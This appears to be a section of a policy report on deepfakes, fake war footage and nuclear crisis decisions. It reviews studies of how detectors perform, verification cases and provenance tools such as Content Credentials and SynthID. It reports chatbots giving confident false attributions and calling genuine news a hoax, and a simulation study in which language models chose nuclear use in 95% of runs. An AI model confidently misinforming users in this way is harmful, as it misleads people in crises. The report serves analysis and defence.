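Nuclear commanders have traditionally relied almost entirely on official, classified systems in a crisis, which the 2019 workshop report says may have limited the influence of false information. The report assumes that social media acts only "at the margin" and that no commander would decide whether to use nuclear weapons based on posts alone, but it says this assumption may be wrong. The larger concern in the report is that a post could tip an uncertain assessment from "no attack underway" to "possible attack".

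Political leaders are also less insulated from fabricated images than warning staff are. A president carries a phone, and officials outside the nuclear system use ordinary intelligence tools. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that even seemingly unrelated AI applications, such as software that analyses images or helps plan missions, can amplify other inputs to nuclear decisions. NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts about the risks of AI for nuclear security, but their answers varied and it claims no consensus.

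Using several sensor types is a better defence, because a fake video cannot produce matching satellite and radar readings. Warning staff also expect errors, and they handled more than a thousand false alarms in eight years without a disaster. But those alarms were not part of a deception. A hostile state or group could release its fakes during a real missile test, so that the false evidence arrived at the same time as an ambiguous sensor reading.

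Leaders have also tended to be cautious. In 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days amid many false reports, then agreed to a ceasefire. No leader wants to start a nuclear war over a clip that may be fake, and knowing about deepfakes should make leaders slower to believe one. But a leader who distrusts all video may also dismiss a genuine message from an adversary who is trying to calm things down.

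Leaders need time to reach a cautious decision. The guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026) says that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and later discarded them. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) adds that President Kennedy had 13 days, and that nobody had the technology to turn parts of the American public against him in real time. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors, could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

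The commentary mainly argues that researchers and officials worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons. It says governments will not hand over that decision because leaders trust their own judgement, no data exist for training a machine to fight a nuclear war, and an enemy could manipulate the machine's inputs. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* disagrees that the danger is remote and says AI has already entered the nuclear domain. The two partly address different issues, since software can speed up warning without having any power to launch weapons.

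None of this counts against the deepfake argument. The commentary lists deepfakes among the likelier dangers and says they have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It cites American and Pakistani leaders who have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them. This shows that such images reach national leaders, but not that a leader has taken one as evidence of an attack and prepared to respond.

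### What exercises and simulations have tested

The October 2018 workshop dealt with social media and nuclear warning. Participants developed four crisis scenarios, set in Korea, South Asia, Europe and the Taiwan Strait, and looked for "circuit breakers" that might stop each one. Direct contact between trusted senior people helped in all four. For the European crisis, participants proposed an international body solely to collect sensor data on possible nuclear incidents and share it with every side. These were discussions among people who knew the subject of the exercise, so they can suggest how a crisis might unfold but not how often a fake would change a decision.

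In early 2026 a study at King's College London gave three language models the roles of national leaders in a nuclear crisis, along with intelligence assessments and a range of escalation options. The models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations, according to AI Frontiers. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says such results offer limited insight into real escalation. They are even less informative here, because the question is how people would interpret a doubtful warning after seeing a fake.

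An experiment could measure whether a fabricated video of an attack changes how trained warning officers read ambiguous sensor data. All the officers would assess the same readings. One group would not see the video, a second would see it first, and a third would see it and then learn that it was fake. If the third group still identified more of the faint traces as missiles than the first group did, exposing a fake within minutes would not be enough to undo its effect. Repeating the test with fewer sensor readings, or none, would show how much worse the problem is for a country like North Korea, which has no long-range sensors to check the video against.

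## Telling real images from fabricated ones

Analysts can test a suspicious clip by examining the file for signs of fabrication or by checking whether the event took place. Software examines a file in seconds, but in tests in 2025 and 2026 it was far less reliable than some of its sellers claim. Checking the event gives firmer answers but usually takes longer than decision-makers have in a crisis.

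### How detectors work

Most detectors are neural networks that have learned from large collections of genuine and generated files. The network gives each new file a score, and files above a chosen threshold count as fake. Gazis and colleagues group the evidence that detectors use into four kinds:

- **Spatial:** flaws within one picture, such as shadows that point in different directions or a fence that merges with the barrier behind it.
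- **Temporal:** changes between frames that have no physical cause, such as a building that gains a window.
- **Frequency:** faint regular patterns that generators leave in the fine detail of a picture and cameras do not. People can't see them, but software can measure them.
- **Physiological:** signs from the body, above all lips that move out of step with the voice.

A clip of an explosion that shows no people provides no physiological evidence. The spatial evidence is also weaker, because there is no correct shape to compare the smoke with.

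### Why they fail on new material

A detector learns whatever differences separate the fake files from the genuine ones in its training data, and those differences may have little to do with fabrication. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found an example in Skyra, a model that other researchers had trained to detect generated video. One version caught 34% of the clips from one generator when their length varied, and 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. Skyra receives a time stamp with each frame. When the researchers replaced the time stamps with frame numbers, without changing the pictures, most of the difference in its results between five-second clips and others disappeared. Skyra had apparently learned to treat a length of exactly five seconds as a sign of fakery.

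New generators cause a similar problem, because their output lacks the flaws that older detectors rely on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that two video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type behind most current generators. Training on recent examples cut the gap to 5.4%, but this retraining can start only after examples of the new fakes exist.

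Compression removes the fine detail that frequency methods rely on, and social platforms compress nearly everything. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images and found that ordinary JPEG compression could lower their scores significantly. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a video as people share it. Specialised detectors like Skyra caught an average of 46% of the fakes before the simulated sharing and 1.4% after it, because they then classed almost every clip as real. An officer who receives a clip through several messaging apps is likely to have a copy degraded in this way.

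Many detectors are also built for faces. Chandra and colleagues tested only images and videos that contained a realistic face, so their widely cited scores don't measure how well detectors work on images of burning ships or damaged airports. Off-the-shelf detectors were 17.4% less accurate on the test videos when the manipulation affected something other than a face, such as an object or the location.

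### Scores on real social media posts

The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

Chandra and colleagues tested deepfake detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. The AUC of freely available detectors was 45% to 50% lower on this material than on older academic tests. The best commercial products did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung later retuned a simple open detector and almost matched the best commercial one on the same images (*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, 2025).

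*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Purdue University study, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos about politics that had circulated on social media. Several commercial tools and chatbots did well on images, but all of them did worse on video. The accuracy figures can be misleading because most of the items were fake. A program that called everything fake would have correctly classified 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Four of the nine commercial tools beat that baseline on images, but none of the three tested on video did. Some companies advertised accuracy above 98%, while four of the tools tested scored below 65%.

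*AuViRe* (2025) describes a detector that compares speech with lip movements. The detector's AUC was 99.9% on academic videos and 75.5% on videos from social media.

| Test | Material | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Suspicious posts from 2024, faces only | Accuracy, commercial tools | 82% images, 78% video, 89% audio |
| Castaneda and colleagues | The same images | Accuracy, retuned open detector | 81% |
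| Lin and colleagues | Political posts, 2018 to 2025 | AUC, academic detectors | 75% images, 74% video |
| Lin and colleagues | The same posts | AUC, commercial tools | 96% images, 78% video |
| Lin and colleagues | The same posts | AUC, chatbots | 97% images, 85% video |
| *AuViRe* | Social media videos of speech | AUC | 75.5% |

### A test on crisis footage

Liang and colleagues ran the test closest to the problem of false crisis signals. They collected 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other emergencies, then made 16,056 fakes by having nine video generators continue each scene from its first frame. Someone probably did something similar with the old photograph of Evin prison's gate. The researchers made the fakes themselves rather than collecting them from social media, and the main scores combine all types of emergency, so they do not show how well detectors do on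 war footage alone.

Seven conventional detectors averaged an AUC of 44% to 57%, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the AUC was below 50%, meaning the detector tended to rate genuine clips as more likely to be fake than the fakes themselves. General-purpose AI models were not much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 63% across real and generated clips. GPT-5.5 recognised fewer than 5% of the fakes because it labelled nearly everything real.

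Twenty human reviewers also watched the clips without being told which were fake. They identified the generated clips as fake 60% of the time, but only 41% and 45% of the time for the two most convincing generators. They also mistook genuine clips for fakes 23% of the time. That mistake could lead someone to dismiss footage of an actual attack.

### What a detector's warning is worth

Even a very good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose 10,000 clips arrive during a crisis and 200 of them are fake. The detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips (these errors are false positives):

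- Fakes flagged: 200 × 0.95 = 190
- Genuine clips flagged: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490
- Share of flagged clips that are fake: 190 ÷ 680 ≈ 28%

Nearly three-quarters of the warnings are false because genuine clips far outnumber fake ones. If half of the 10,000 clips were fake, the same detector would flag 4,750 fakes and 250 genuine clips, so 95% of its warnings would be correct.

Clips the detector does not flag are more likely to be fake when fakes are common. When fakes are rare, 10 of the 9,320 unflagged clips are fake, or about 0.1%. When half the clips are fake, 250 of the 5,000 unflagged ones are, or 5%. Staff in an operations room should therefore distrust the warnings when fakes are rare and the all-clears when fakes are common, but they will seldom know how common fakes are. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to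 CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. But the share among clips of one airbase on one evening could be much lower or higher, and an enemy can raise it by posting more fakes.

The results from Liang and colleagues show how far real performance is from this example:

| Who or what judges the clips | Fakes caught | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct if 2% are fake | Flags that are correct if half are fake |
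|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imagined detector | 95% | 5% | 28% | 95% |
| Human reviewers | 60% | 23% | 5% | 73% |
| Seven detectors, average on their best generator | 7.5% | 5% | 3% | 60% |

If 2% of clips were fake, 3% of the clips flagged by the real detectors would be fake, which is hardly better than picking clips at random.

At ten minutes per clip, one person would need 113 hours to check the 680 flagged clips. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would cut the list to about 205 clips, 88% of them fake. But detectors trained on similar files are likely to make similar errors. Calling someone at the place shown in the clip is a better second check because it does not depend on the file.

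In an operations room, a detector is best used to help decide which clips to examine first. Staff should not discard a report of an attack because software flagged the video, and they should prioritize the clips that would matter most if real, whatever their scores.

### Checking a video step by step: RAF Lakenheath

On the evening of 13 November 2026, American security forces responded to "suspected unauthorized drone activity" over RAF Lakenheath, a base in eastern England that houses US Air Force fighters. Altman (2026) reports in *Suspected Drones Over RAF Lakenheath Just Triggered Security Response* that American bases in England had raised their alert levels earlier that week, reportedly because of threats from Iran. People then shared a video of fast-moving red lights in the sky and claimed it showed the incident.

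Open-source verification, or checking a claim against public evidence, usually begins with a search for the earliest copy. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, recommends taking a screenshot and running a reverse image search on it with a tool such as Google's or TinEye. Full Fact, in *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026), established that the video had been online since at least 31 May, more than five months before the suspected drone incident. The date was enough to show that the video wasn't of the incident, without identifying the lights or where they were filmed. A search that finds nothing proves little, because neither a newly generated clip nor genuine footage of a new attack has an older copy.

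Investigators next try to establish where and when the scene was filmed. They compare buildings, roads and signs with maps and satellite pictures, and use shadows and weather to estimate the time. After the attack on the school in Minab in February 2026, journalists found the site by matching satellite pictures with two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings that had identifiable signs, according to the EBU survey. Witness videos then confirmed the area. Red lights in the sky give investigators much less to match, so this step might have failed at Lakenheath.

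Investigators also look for footage from other angles, because an incident above a large base surrounded by villages should produce more than one video. That night, an account that follows military activity posted a separate clip with what it said was the sound of sirens near RAF Mildenhall, a neighbouring base. The clip supported the reports of an alarm but did not show what had set it off.

Finally, investigators can compare the claim with instruments that the person who posted the clip does not control:

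- **Flight trackers** show aircraft that broadcast their position. Small drones generally don't, so an empty map would not have ruled them out at Lakenheath. A tracker is more useful for finding ordinary aircraft that people have mistaken for drones, which is the explanation in the title of *Lakenheath "Drones" - Three Planes in Formation*, a thread on the forum Metabunk.
- **Seismic stations** can register a large explosion, but may miss a small one or one in the air.
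- **Heat-sensing satellites** can show a fire, but not who or what started it.
- **Satellite photographs** can show damage. They would have been no help here, since the Air Force said that the incident had affected no personnel, aircraft or infrastructure.

How long all this takes depends on the clip and on who is doing the work. The times below are rough estimates, not measurements:

| Check | Likely time |
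|---|---|
| Earliest copy | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Flight trackers | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Other angles and witnesses | 10 minutes to an hour |
| Seismic records | 10 minutes to an hour |
| Place and time | 30 minutes to several hours |
| Heat readings | Up to several hours |
| New satellite photographs | Several hours to several days |

In 2023 the American stock market fell and began to recover within about four minutes of a trading account's post about the Pentagon. A president facing a missile with a 30-minute flight might have 7 to 13 minutes to spare. Searching for an earlier copy of an image and looking at a flight tracker are probably the only checks quick enough for either situation. Full Fact's search may have taken only minutes, but it didn't publish its article until 18 November, five days after the incident it covered.

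Some quick tips also go out of date. In March, Tuquero suggested that a clip of eight seconds or less might be AI-generated, because some generators could not make longer ones. Leading generators now usually make longer clips.

Refuting the video did not settle what had happened at the base. That night, Britain's Ministry of Defence said that the situation was resolved and that it was still working to establish the facts, according to Greatest Hits Radio's *Suspected unauthorised drone activity over RAF Lakenheath in Suffolk prompts response*. On 28 November the Financial Times reported that American counter-drone technology had repelled about six drones, which nobody recovered, and that unnamed sources suspected Iran. The Stochastic Parrot's *Six Drones Over Lakenheath* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found that other outlets had repeated the story, two of them opening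 with the same sentence. Readers might have mistaken these repeats for independent confirmation. The incident was probably real, but the evidence for its details comes from a few anonymous people.

### Fabricated satellite pictures

Satellite pictures look like neutral technical evidence, and few viewers know what a foreign radar station should look like from above. Software made to detect fake videos of people is little help because, as *Deepfake Geography* (2025) points out, satellite images lack the cues that face detectors use. The study trained detectors on about 134,000 real and generated pictures. In its examples, a generated city has repeated textures and abrupt changes between areas, while real countryside changes gradually. Models that compare distant parts of a picture performed better, which makes sense because a patch of roofs may look normal until the same patch appears elsewhere.

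That approach suits pictures that are entirely artificial. In a conflict, someone may prefer to alter part of a real picture, as happened with the Tehran Times image of an American radar base in Qatar. Nearly every pixel may then be genuine, and a single score for the whole picture could miss the change. Some detectors therefore mark the altered area. Two collections of test images for these detectors appeared in 2026, *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) in August and *GDD* (2026) in November. Both cite a method from 2018, so the problem is older than the current generators. A detector that scores well on such a collection would still need testing on fakes from a real war, for the same reasons as with video.

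The best way to check a satellite image is to compare it with another picture of the same place. An analyst can ask the satellite company for the original, or find an image that a different satellite took on the same day. Older images can also reveal a fake. If a picture said to show new damage has the same parked cars and shadows as one from last year, someone has probably edited the older picture.

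Checking a suspect image against recent commercial satellite images fails when companies withhold or delay them. They may have good reason to, since a sharp picture of a damaged base also shows the attacker where to aim next. But the delay leaves journalists with nothing recent to compare, and a fake may be the only "new" picture in circulation. Free images from public satellites can fill part of the gap. They are usually coarse, so they may show a burned-out refinery but not a hole in a radar dome. Governments with their own satellites can still check for themselves, but everyone else has to trust a government's account or wait. That could include a state without good satellites during a crisis with a state that has them.

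Irish journalists used satellite pictures to identify damage in the Iran war, but the pictures were taken two days after the bombing began, far too late for a leader deciding whether to retaliate.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. During the first weeks of the Iran war, BBC Verify found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, was identifying AI-generated videos and photographs as genuine. The Guardian found similar errors by Grok and Google's Gemini.

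The chatbots also rejected genuine pictures. One aerial photograph showed the graves dug for the victims of the Minab school attack. Gemini placed it in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, after the 2023 earthquakes, and Grok described it as a burial of Covid-19 victims in Jakarta in July 2021. Both answers were wrong, but they were specific enough to sound like the result of a search. Anyone who asked both chatbots would have seen that they disagreed.

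In another case, Grok wrongly attributed a genuine photograph of the destroyed school to a 2021 attack in Kabul. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE, one of the outlets that had used the photograph, found that Grok repeated the mistake for hours and labeled the news reports a hoax. Its answers relied on unsupported messages from disinformation accounts. People then cited Grok's answer as proof that the broadcaster had published a fake.

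These failures seem to conflict with the study by Lin and colleagues, in which ChatGPT had an AUC of 97% on political images. ChatGPT probably did well there because paid chatbots can search the web, as the study notes, and many of the images were well-known fakes, so a search could find articles by journalists who had already exposed them. In the first hour after an attack, no such articles exist, and a search may turn up the false posts instead. A chatbot's answer is no more reliable than an anonymous comment if it provides no sources. Tal Hagin, an analyst in Israel who tracks misinformation about the war, told Tuquero that users should always check the sources a chatbot provides and never rely only on its summary.

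### What defence agencies have tested

The best-documented military effort is Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It has ended, but some of its detectors are public, and Lin and colleagues tested three of them on their political images and videos. The results were very poor:

| Detector | AUC, images | Fake images accepted as real | AUC, videos | Fake videos accepted as real |
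|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNDetection | 43% | 82% | 66% | 97% |
| KitwareDetector | 57% | 99% | 54% | 100% |
| GANattribution | 30% | 82% | 51% | 26% |

Lin and colleagues do not conclude that the detectors were badly designed. Their developers had trained them on a small range of older generators, and probably nobody has updated them since the programme ended. The test also used political posts, not battlefield footage. Armed forces may have newer, secret tools, so the scores can't show what an intelligence service could do today, but they do show how quickly a detector loses its value without maintenance. That matters to any ministry that buys one and expects it to last as long as a radar.

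A more useful trial would use the kind of compressed clips of smoke, ships and aircraft that military staff receive, mixed with genuine footage in realistic proportions. It would measure how often staff reached the right decision within ten minutes, with and without the software. Gazis and colleagues recommend that military users combine detectors with specialist review, records of a file's origin and verification through the chain of command, because mistaking a fake for genuine footage, or the reverse, could affect an operation.

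## Proving where an image came from

Content Credentials and watermarks record where a file came from. Gazis and colleagues treat this as a separate question from whether the file looks fake. Content Credentials are signed records that a camera or program attaches to a file, and they mainly help show that a picture is genuine. Watermarks, the hidden signals in some AI output, mainly help identify fakes.

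### How Content Credentials work

The standard behind Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media organisations formed in 2021. It merged a project led by Adobe with another led by Microsoft and the BBC. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes how the system works:

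1. A camera or program writes statements about the file, such as when it took the picture or whether AI helped to make it. These statements form a manifest.
2. It computes a hash of the file and adds it to the manifest. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. A certificate identifies the signer.
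4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program records the change, computes a new hash and signs again.
5. Anyone can then check the file. Their software verifies the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones, and computes the hash again to see whether it matches.

If someone edits the file in a program that does not support the standard, the hash no longer matches. The mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not how.

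### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since a particular key signed it. The statements in the manifest could still be false, so a viewer has to decide whether to trust the signer. A camera would also correctly sign a photograph of a staged explosion on a film set, or of a screen showing a deepfake.

Signatures should work better against miscaptioned footage. If the clip of red lights that people linked to RAF Lakenheath had carried a signed date, viewers could have seen at once that it was months old. Ordinary date metadata is much weaker evidence because anyone can edit it. Young and colleagues warn that someone could change the date on a picture of a past disaster to make it look current, and recommend that checking tools ignore unsigned dates.

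A signature can also help someone whose genuine footage others call fake. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against that accusation. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and so has an interest in its success, but the argument is sound. A detector can only give a probability, while a photographer with a signed original can show that nobody has altered the file since the camera recorded it.

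### Watermarks in AI output

The most widely used watermark is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that it can work with any image generator because a separate program, the encoder, adds the mark after the image is generated. The encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and a matching decoder looks for the changes. In audio, the mark is in the sound frequencies. Because the mark is part of the picture or sound, it can survive a screenshot that would discard a manifest.

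Google opened its SynthID checking website to the public in October 2026. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site looks for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that Apple will join soon. For video and audio, the site also shows which segments carry the mark.

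Detecting a watermark is strong evidence that AI made or edited the file. In Google's tests, a version of the image watermark for partner companies remained detectable in 99.72% of marked images after the worst alterations tested. The decoder wrongly reported a mark in 0.1% of unmarked images. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for the public website, which may perform differently on compressed war footage.

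A negative result means much less. The file may come from a generator that adds no SynthID mark, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. The previous section imagined 10,000 clips arriving during a crisis. Suppose now that half of the fakes among them come from tools that add the mark, that the decoder finds 99% of those marks, and that it wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine clips:

| | If 2% of clips are fake | If half are fake |
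|---|---|---|
| Clips flagged | 109 | 2,480 |
| Flagged clips that are fake | 91% | 99.8% |
| Clips not flagged | 9,891 | 7,520 |
| Unflagged clips that are fake | 1% | 34% |

When 2% of the clips are fake, 91% of the flags are correct, compared with 28% for the hypothetical detector in the previous section. But if fakes are common, a clip that passes the check is still fairly likely to be fake. If every faker used a generator without the mark, passing would be no evidence that a clip is real.

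People also need to choose the right checker. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says its chatbot, Gemini, recognises only content from Google's own tools, even though other companies now use SynthID. OpenAI lists images, audio and PDFs, but not video, as files its checker supports. Google's website covers more companies but limits daily use and bans bulk checking, so an operations room could not use it to screen thousands of clips. The site deletes uploads after checking them but keeps a digital signature of each file for 24 hours, which could matter to anyone handling secret footage.

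### The Kerch bridge video

On 16 and 17 November 2026, Ukraine attacked the Kerch Strait Bridge, which connects Russian-occupied Crimea with Russia. An X account called @Sueta_inc then posted a video that supposedly showed huge sections of the bridge lying in the water. Lead Stories checked the clip with SynthID and found a watermark indicating that the video "was made or edited with Google AI". Hive, a conventional detector, rated it 98.6% likely to contain AI-generated or deepfake content. The screenshots' file names suggest that Lead Stories ran the two checks within six minutes of each other.

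The watermark let the fact-checkers identify the company whose software someone had used, which a detector score could not have done. It did not identify the user or show what had happened to the bridge. The caption said that an arch and a section of road had collapsed, and Ukraine's security service also said that the attack had destroyed an arch and the road beneath it, so anyone who concluded from the watermark that the bridge was intact would probably have been wrong.

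In March, ten days after a laundry fire on the American aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, the X account @georgegalloway posted a video that supposedly showed the damage. Lead Stories found SynthID marks throughout the video. The fire had nothing to do with combat, but footage of a damaged carrier could easily have suggested an Iranian strike.

October's fake video of an airliner exploding in Riyadh had no SynthID watermark, so an editor who treated the lack of a watermark as proof of authenticity could have published it.

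A SynthID result of "made or edited" with AI can also apply to a genuine picture. A photographer who uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust, for example, may end up with a watermarked file. Young and colleagues warn that someone could do this deliberately to make authentic evidence look synthetic. They recommend that checking tools show the original picture and mark the area that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. Content Credentials can carry this information, but a report that only confirms a watermark does not.

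### Advice from the National Security Agency

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, Canadian and British partners published guidance on Content Credentials. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) is meant for organisations in general, especially those in national security, defence and law enforcement. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) also lists businesses of all sizes as intended readers.

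The guidance tells organisations to start by preserving existing metadata whenever they receive, store or pass on a file, including when they exchange files with suppliers. It also advises them to work with the groups that develop the standard, and then to decide:

- whether to add credentials when a device records something, during editing or just before publication
- how to show the credentials to viewers
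- where to keep secure originals, preferably in a form that nobody can overwrite
- whether to add a watermark and a searchable fingerprint, so that they can recover credentials that someone has removed

The agencies suggest that providers of satellite pictures consider signing them, and say that satellites already in orbit might gain this ability through a software update. If the original picture of an American radar base had been signed, journalists could have checked the altered version that the Tehran Times posted against it. But the altered copy would only have lacked a valid signature, so readers would have needed the original or some reason to expect a signature.

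The agencies also recommend that organisations authenticate recordings of senior officials. If Pakistan's military had signed all its spokesman's briefings, Indian editors could have looked for a signed original before reporting that he had admitted losing two jets. Signing only helps if editors check for a signature, and they could already have watched the real briefing.

The guidance is advisory and is not evidence that any armed force has adopted the system. The NSA later removed its press release about the guidance but left the document online, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials*.

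### Adoption by 2026

Support for marking AI output has grown faster than support for signing genuine footage. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reports Google's claim that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry the marks. In May the figure was just over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. These totals count a company's output, not the share of fake war footage that carries a mark.

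Fewer devices and organisations sign genuine material:

- **Cameras:** Young and colleagues list models including the Leica M11-P, Nikon Z6 III and Canon EOS R1. Few people who happen to witness an air strike will be carrying one.
- **Phones:** Google's Pixel 10 adds credentials to every photo from its built-in camera app, according to 9to5Google. In May 2026 Google announced that the Pixel 8 and later models would add them to video.
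- **News organisations:** The BBC helped to develop the standard and introduced credentials on its news site in 2024.
- **Platforms:** YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label in 2024. Google says that Instagram will label camera footage too, but Meta, which owns Instagram, did not answer questions about the plan, according to techyes' *Google synthid c2pa content credentials expansion*, a copy of a report by The Verge.

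Young and colleagues expect checks on most files to find no usable record of origin until more companies adopt the standard. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that uploading or downloading a file can remove its credentials, and that resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can break them. OpenAI does not say how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by posting the same signed files to every large platform, downloading them and counting how many still pass the check.

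### Recovering lost credentials

Organisations can reduce the problem of missing metadata by keeping a copy of each manifest in a database. A watermark in the picture can carry a reference number that leads back to the manifest. Software can also find the manifest by searching for close matches to the picture's fingerprint, a looser kind of hash that barely changes when a platform compresses or resizes the picture.

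Recovering a manifest does not restore full confidence in a file. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of these the hash still matched the file exactly. A clip compressed by a messaging app would fail the hash check even if its watermark led to the right manifest.

Finding the manifest could still be very useful to an intelligence officer or journalist. If it leads them to the original file, they can check whether the copy shows the same event. Young and colleagues would make such weaker matches available to forensic investigators but not to the public, who might trust them too much.

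### Stolen keys and determined states

Someone who steals a trusted signing key can give a fabricated picture a valid signature. C2PA can remove the key's certificate from its trusted list, but only after someone discovers and reports the theft. In a crisis that lasts half an hour, the removal could easily come too late.

Some devices protect their keys better than others. A computer's owner can usually change any program on it, including the one that signs files. Android phones and iPhones offer stronger protection, and some expensive cameras have secure chips. According to Young and colleagues, a camera with neither an internet connection nor a secure chip cannot provide high-confidence evidence. This is a serious limitation in a war, when the network may be down. Newer certificates record how secure the signing device was, but the coalition has not decided how to explain these security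 levels to viewers.

Young and colleagues expect states with advanced capabilities to be able to defeat signatures, watermarks and fingerprints. An attacker might also overload a checking service just before releasing a fake. Organisations could still check signatures without the service if they stored major publishers' certificates on their own computers, as the NSA guidance suggests for networks without internet access. A picture of an attack needs independent confirmation even if its signature is valid.

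### Generators that add no mark

Anyone who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can leave out the watermark. SynthID can work with any generator, but the person running the model has to choose to use it. This is the strongest reason to sign genuine footage as well as mark fakes, since signing a real recording doesn't require a faker's cooperation.

Watermarks can still expose fakes made with popular commercial tools, as the Kerch and Ford videos show. Many people who post fake war footage want money or attention and may not bother to look for a generator that doesn't add a watermark. A state that plans to deceive an enemy's leaders has more reason to find one, so watermarks offer the least protection against this kind of fake, which could do the most harm.

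### Witnesses who can't or won't sign

A record of who filmed an attack, where and when could help a hostile government's police find the witness. Content Credentials are voluntary, and creators can leave out their names and other details. A witness could also send the file privately to a news organisation, which could check it and sign the published version. The signature would show that the organisation vouched for the footage, so viewers would have to trust its checks instead of the camera's record.

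Other witnesses have no device that can sign what they record. The NSA guidance says that missing credentials "should not automatically make media less trustworthy", but also that the public will probably become suspicious of unsigned material as more people adopt the system.

That suspicion becomes more reasonable as more genuine recordings carry signatures. Suppose a clip is equally likely to be real or fake before anyone checks for a signature, and fakes never carry a valid one. If 1% of genuine clips are signed, a missing signature raises the probability that the clip is fake only from 50% to 50.3%. If 90% are signed, the probability rises to 91%.

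How much a missing digital signature counts against a clip depends on the share of genuine clips from the place where it was filmed that carry one. If nobody in a bombed town owns a phone that signs its videos, a missing signature is no evidence either way about whether a clip from there is real, even if 90% of genuine clips elsewhere are signed. An editor who treated it as a sign of fakery would reject genuine evidence from the people with the fewest other ways to prove what happened.

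## Official denials, hotlines and platform rules

Signatures and watermarks help only people who check a file, and most people who see a report of an attack don't. Once a false report has spread, someone has to get a correction to them, or at least to the officials who might act on the report.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

One of the best-documented corrections of a false attack warning took place in Hawaii and did not involve a deepfake. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false alert to phones and broadcasters across the state. It read "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII" and told people to take shelter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone companies, investigated, and All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018) reproduces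 its first findings.

A supervisor began an unannounced drill at a change of shift by playing a recording that repeated the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Other officers understood that it was a drill, but the officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had believed it was real. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when the software asked whether he was sure.

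| Time | Event | Minutes after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8:08 | The officer receives the false alert on his own phone | 1 |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor, David Ige, that the alert is false | 2 |
| 8:10 | It tells US Pacific Command and the Honolulu police that there was no launch | 3 |
| 8:12 | It cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but corrects nothing | 5 |
| 8:20 | It posts a denial on Facebook and Twitter | 13 |
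| 8:27 | It settles on a type of message for the correction | 20 |
| 8:30 | The federal emergency agency, FEMA, confirms that choice | 23 |
| 8:31 | A supervisor logs in to create the correction | 24 |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones and broadcasters | 38 |

A missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive. The military heard from the agency within three minutes, but people who relied on the alert system waited until long after the missile would have landed.

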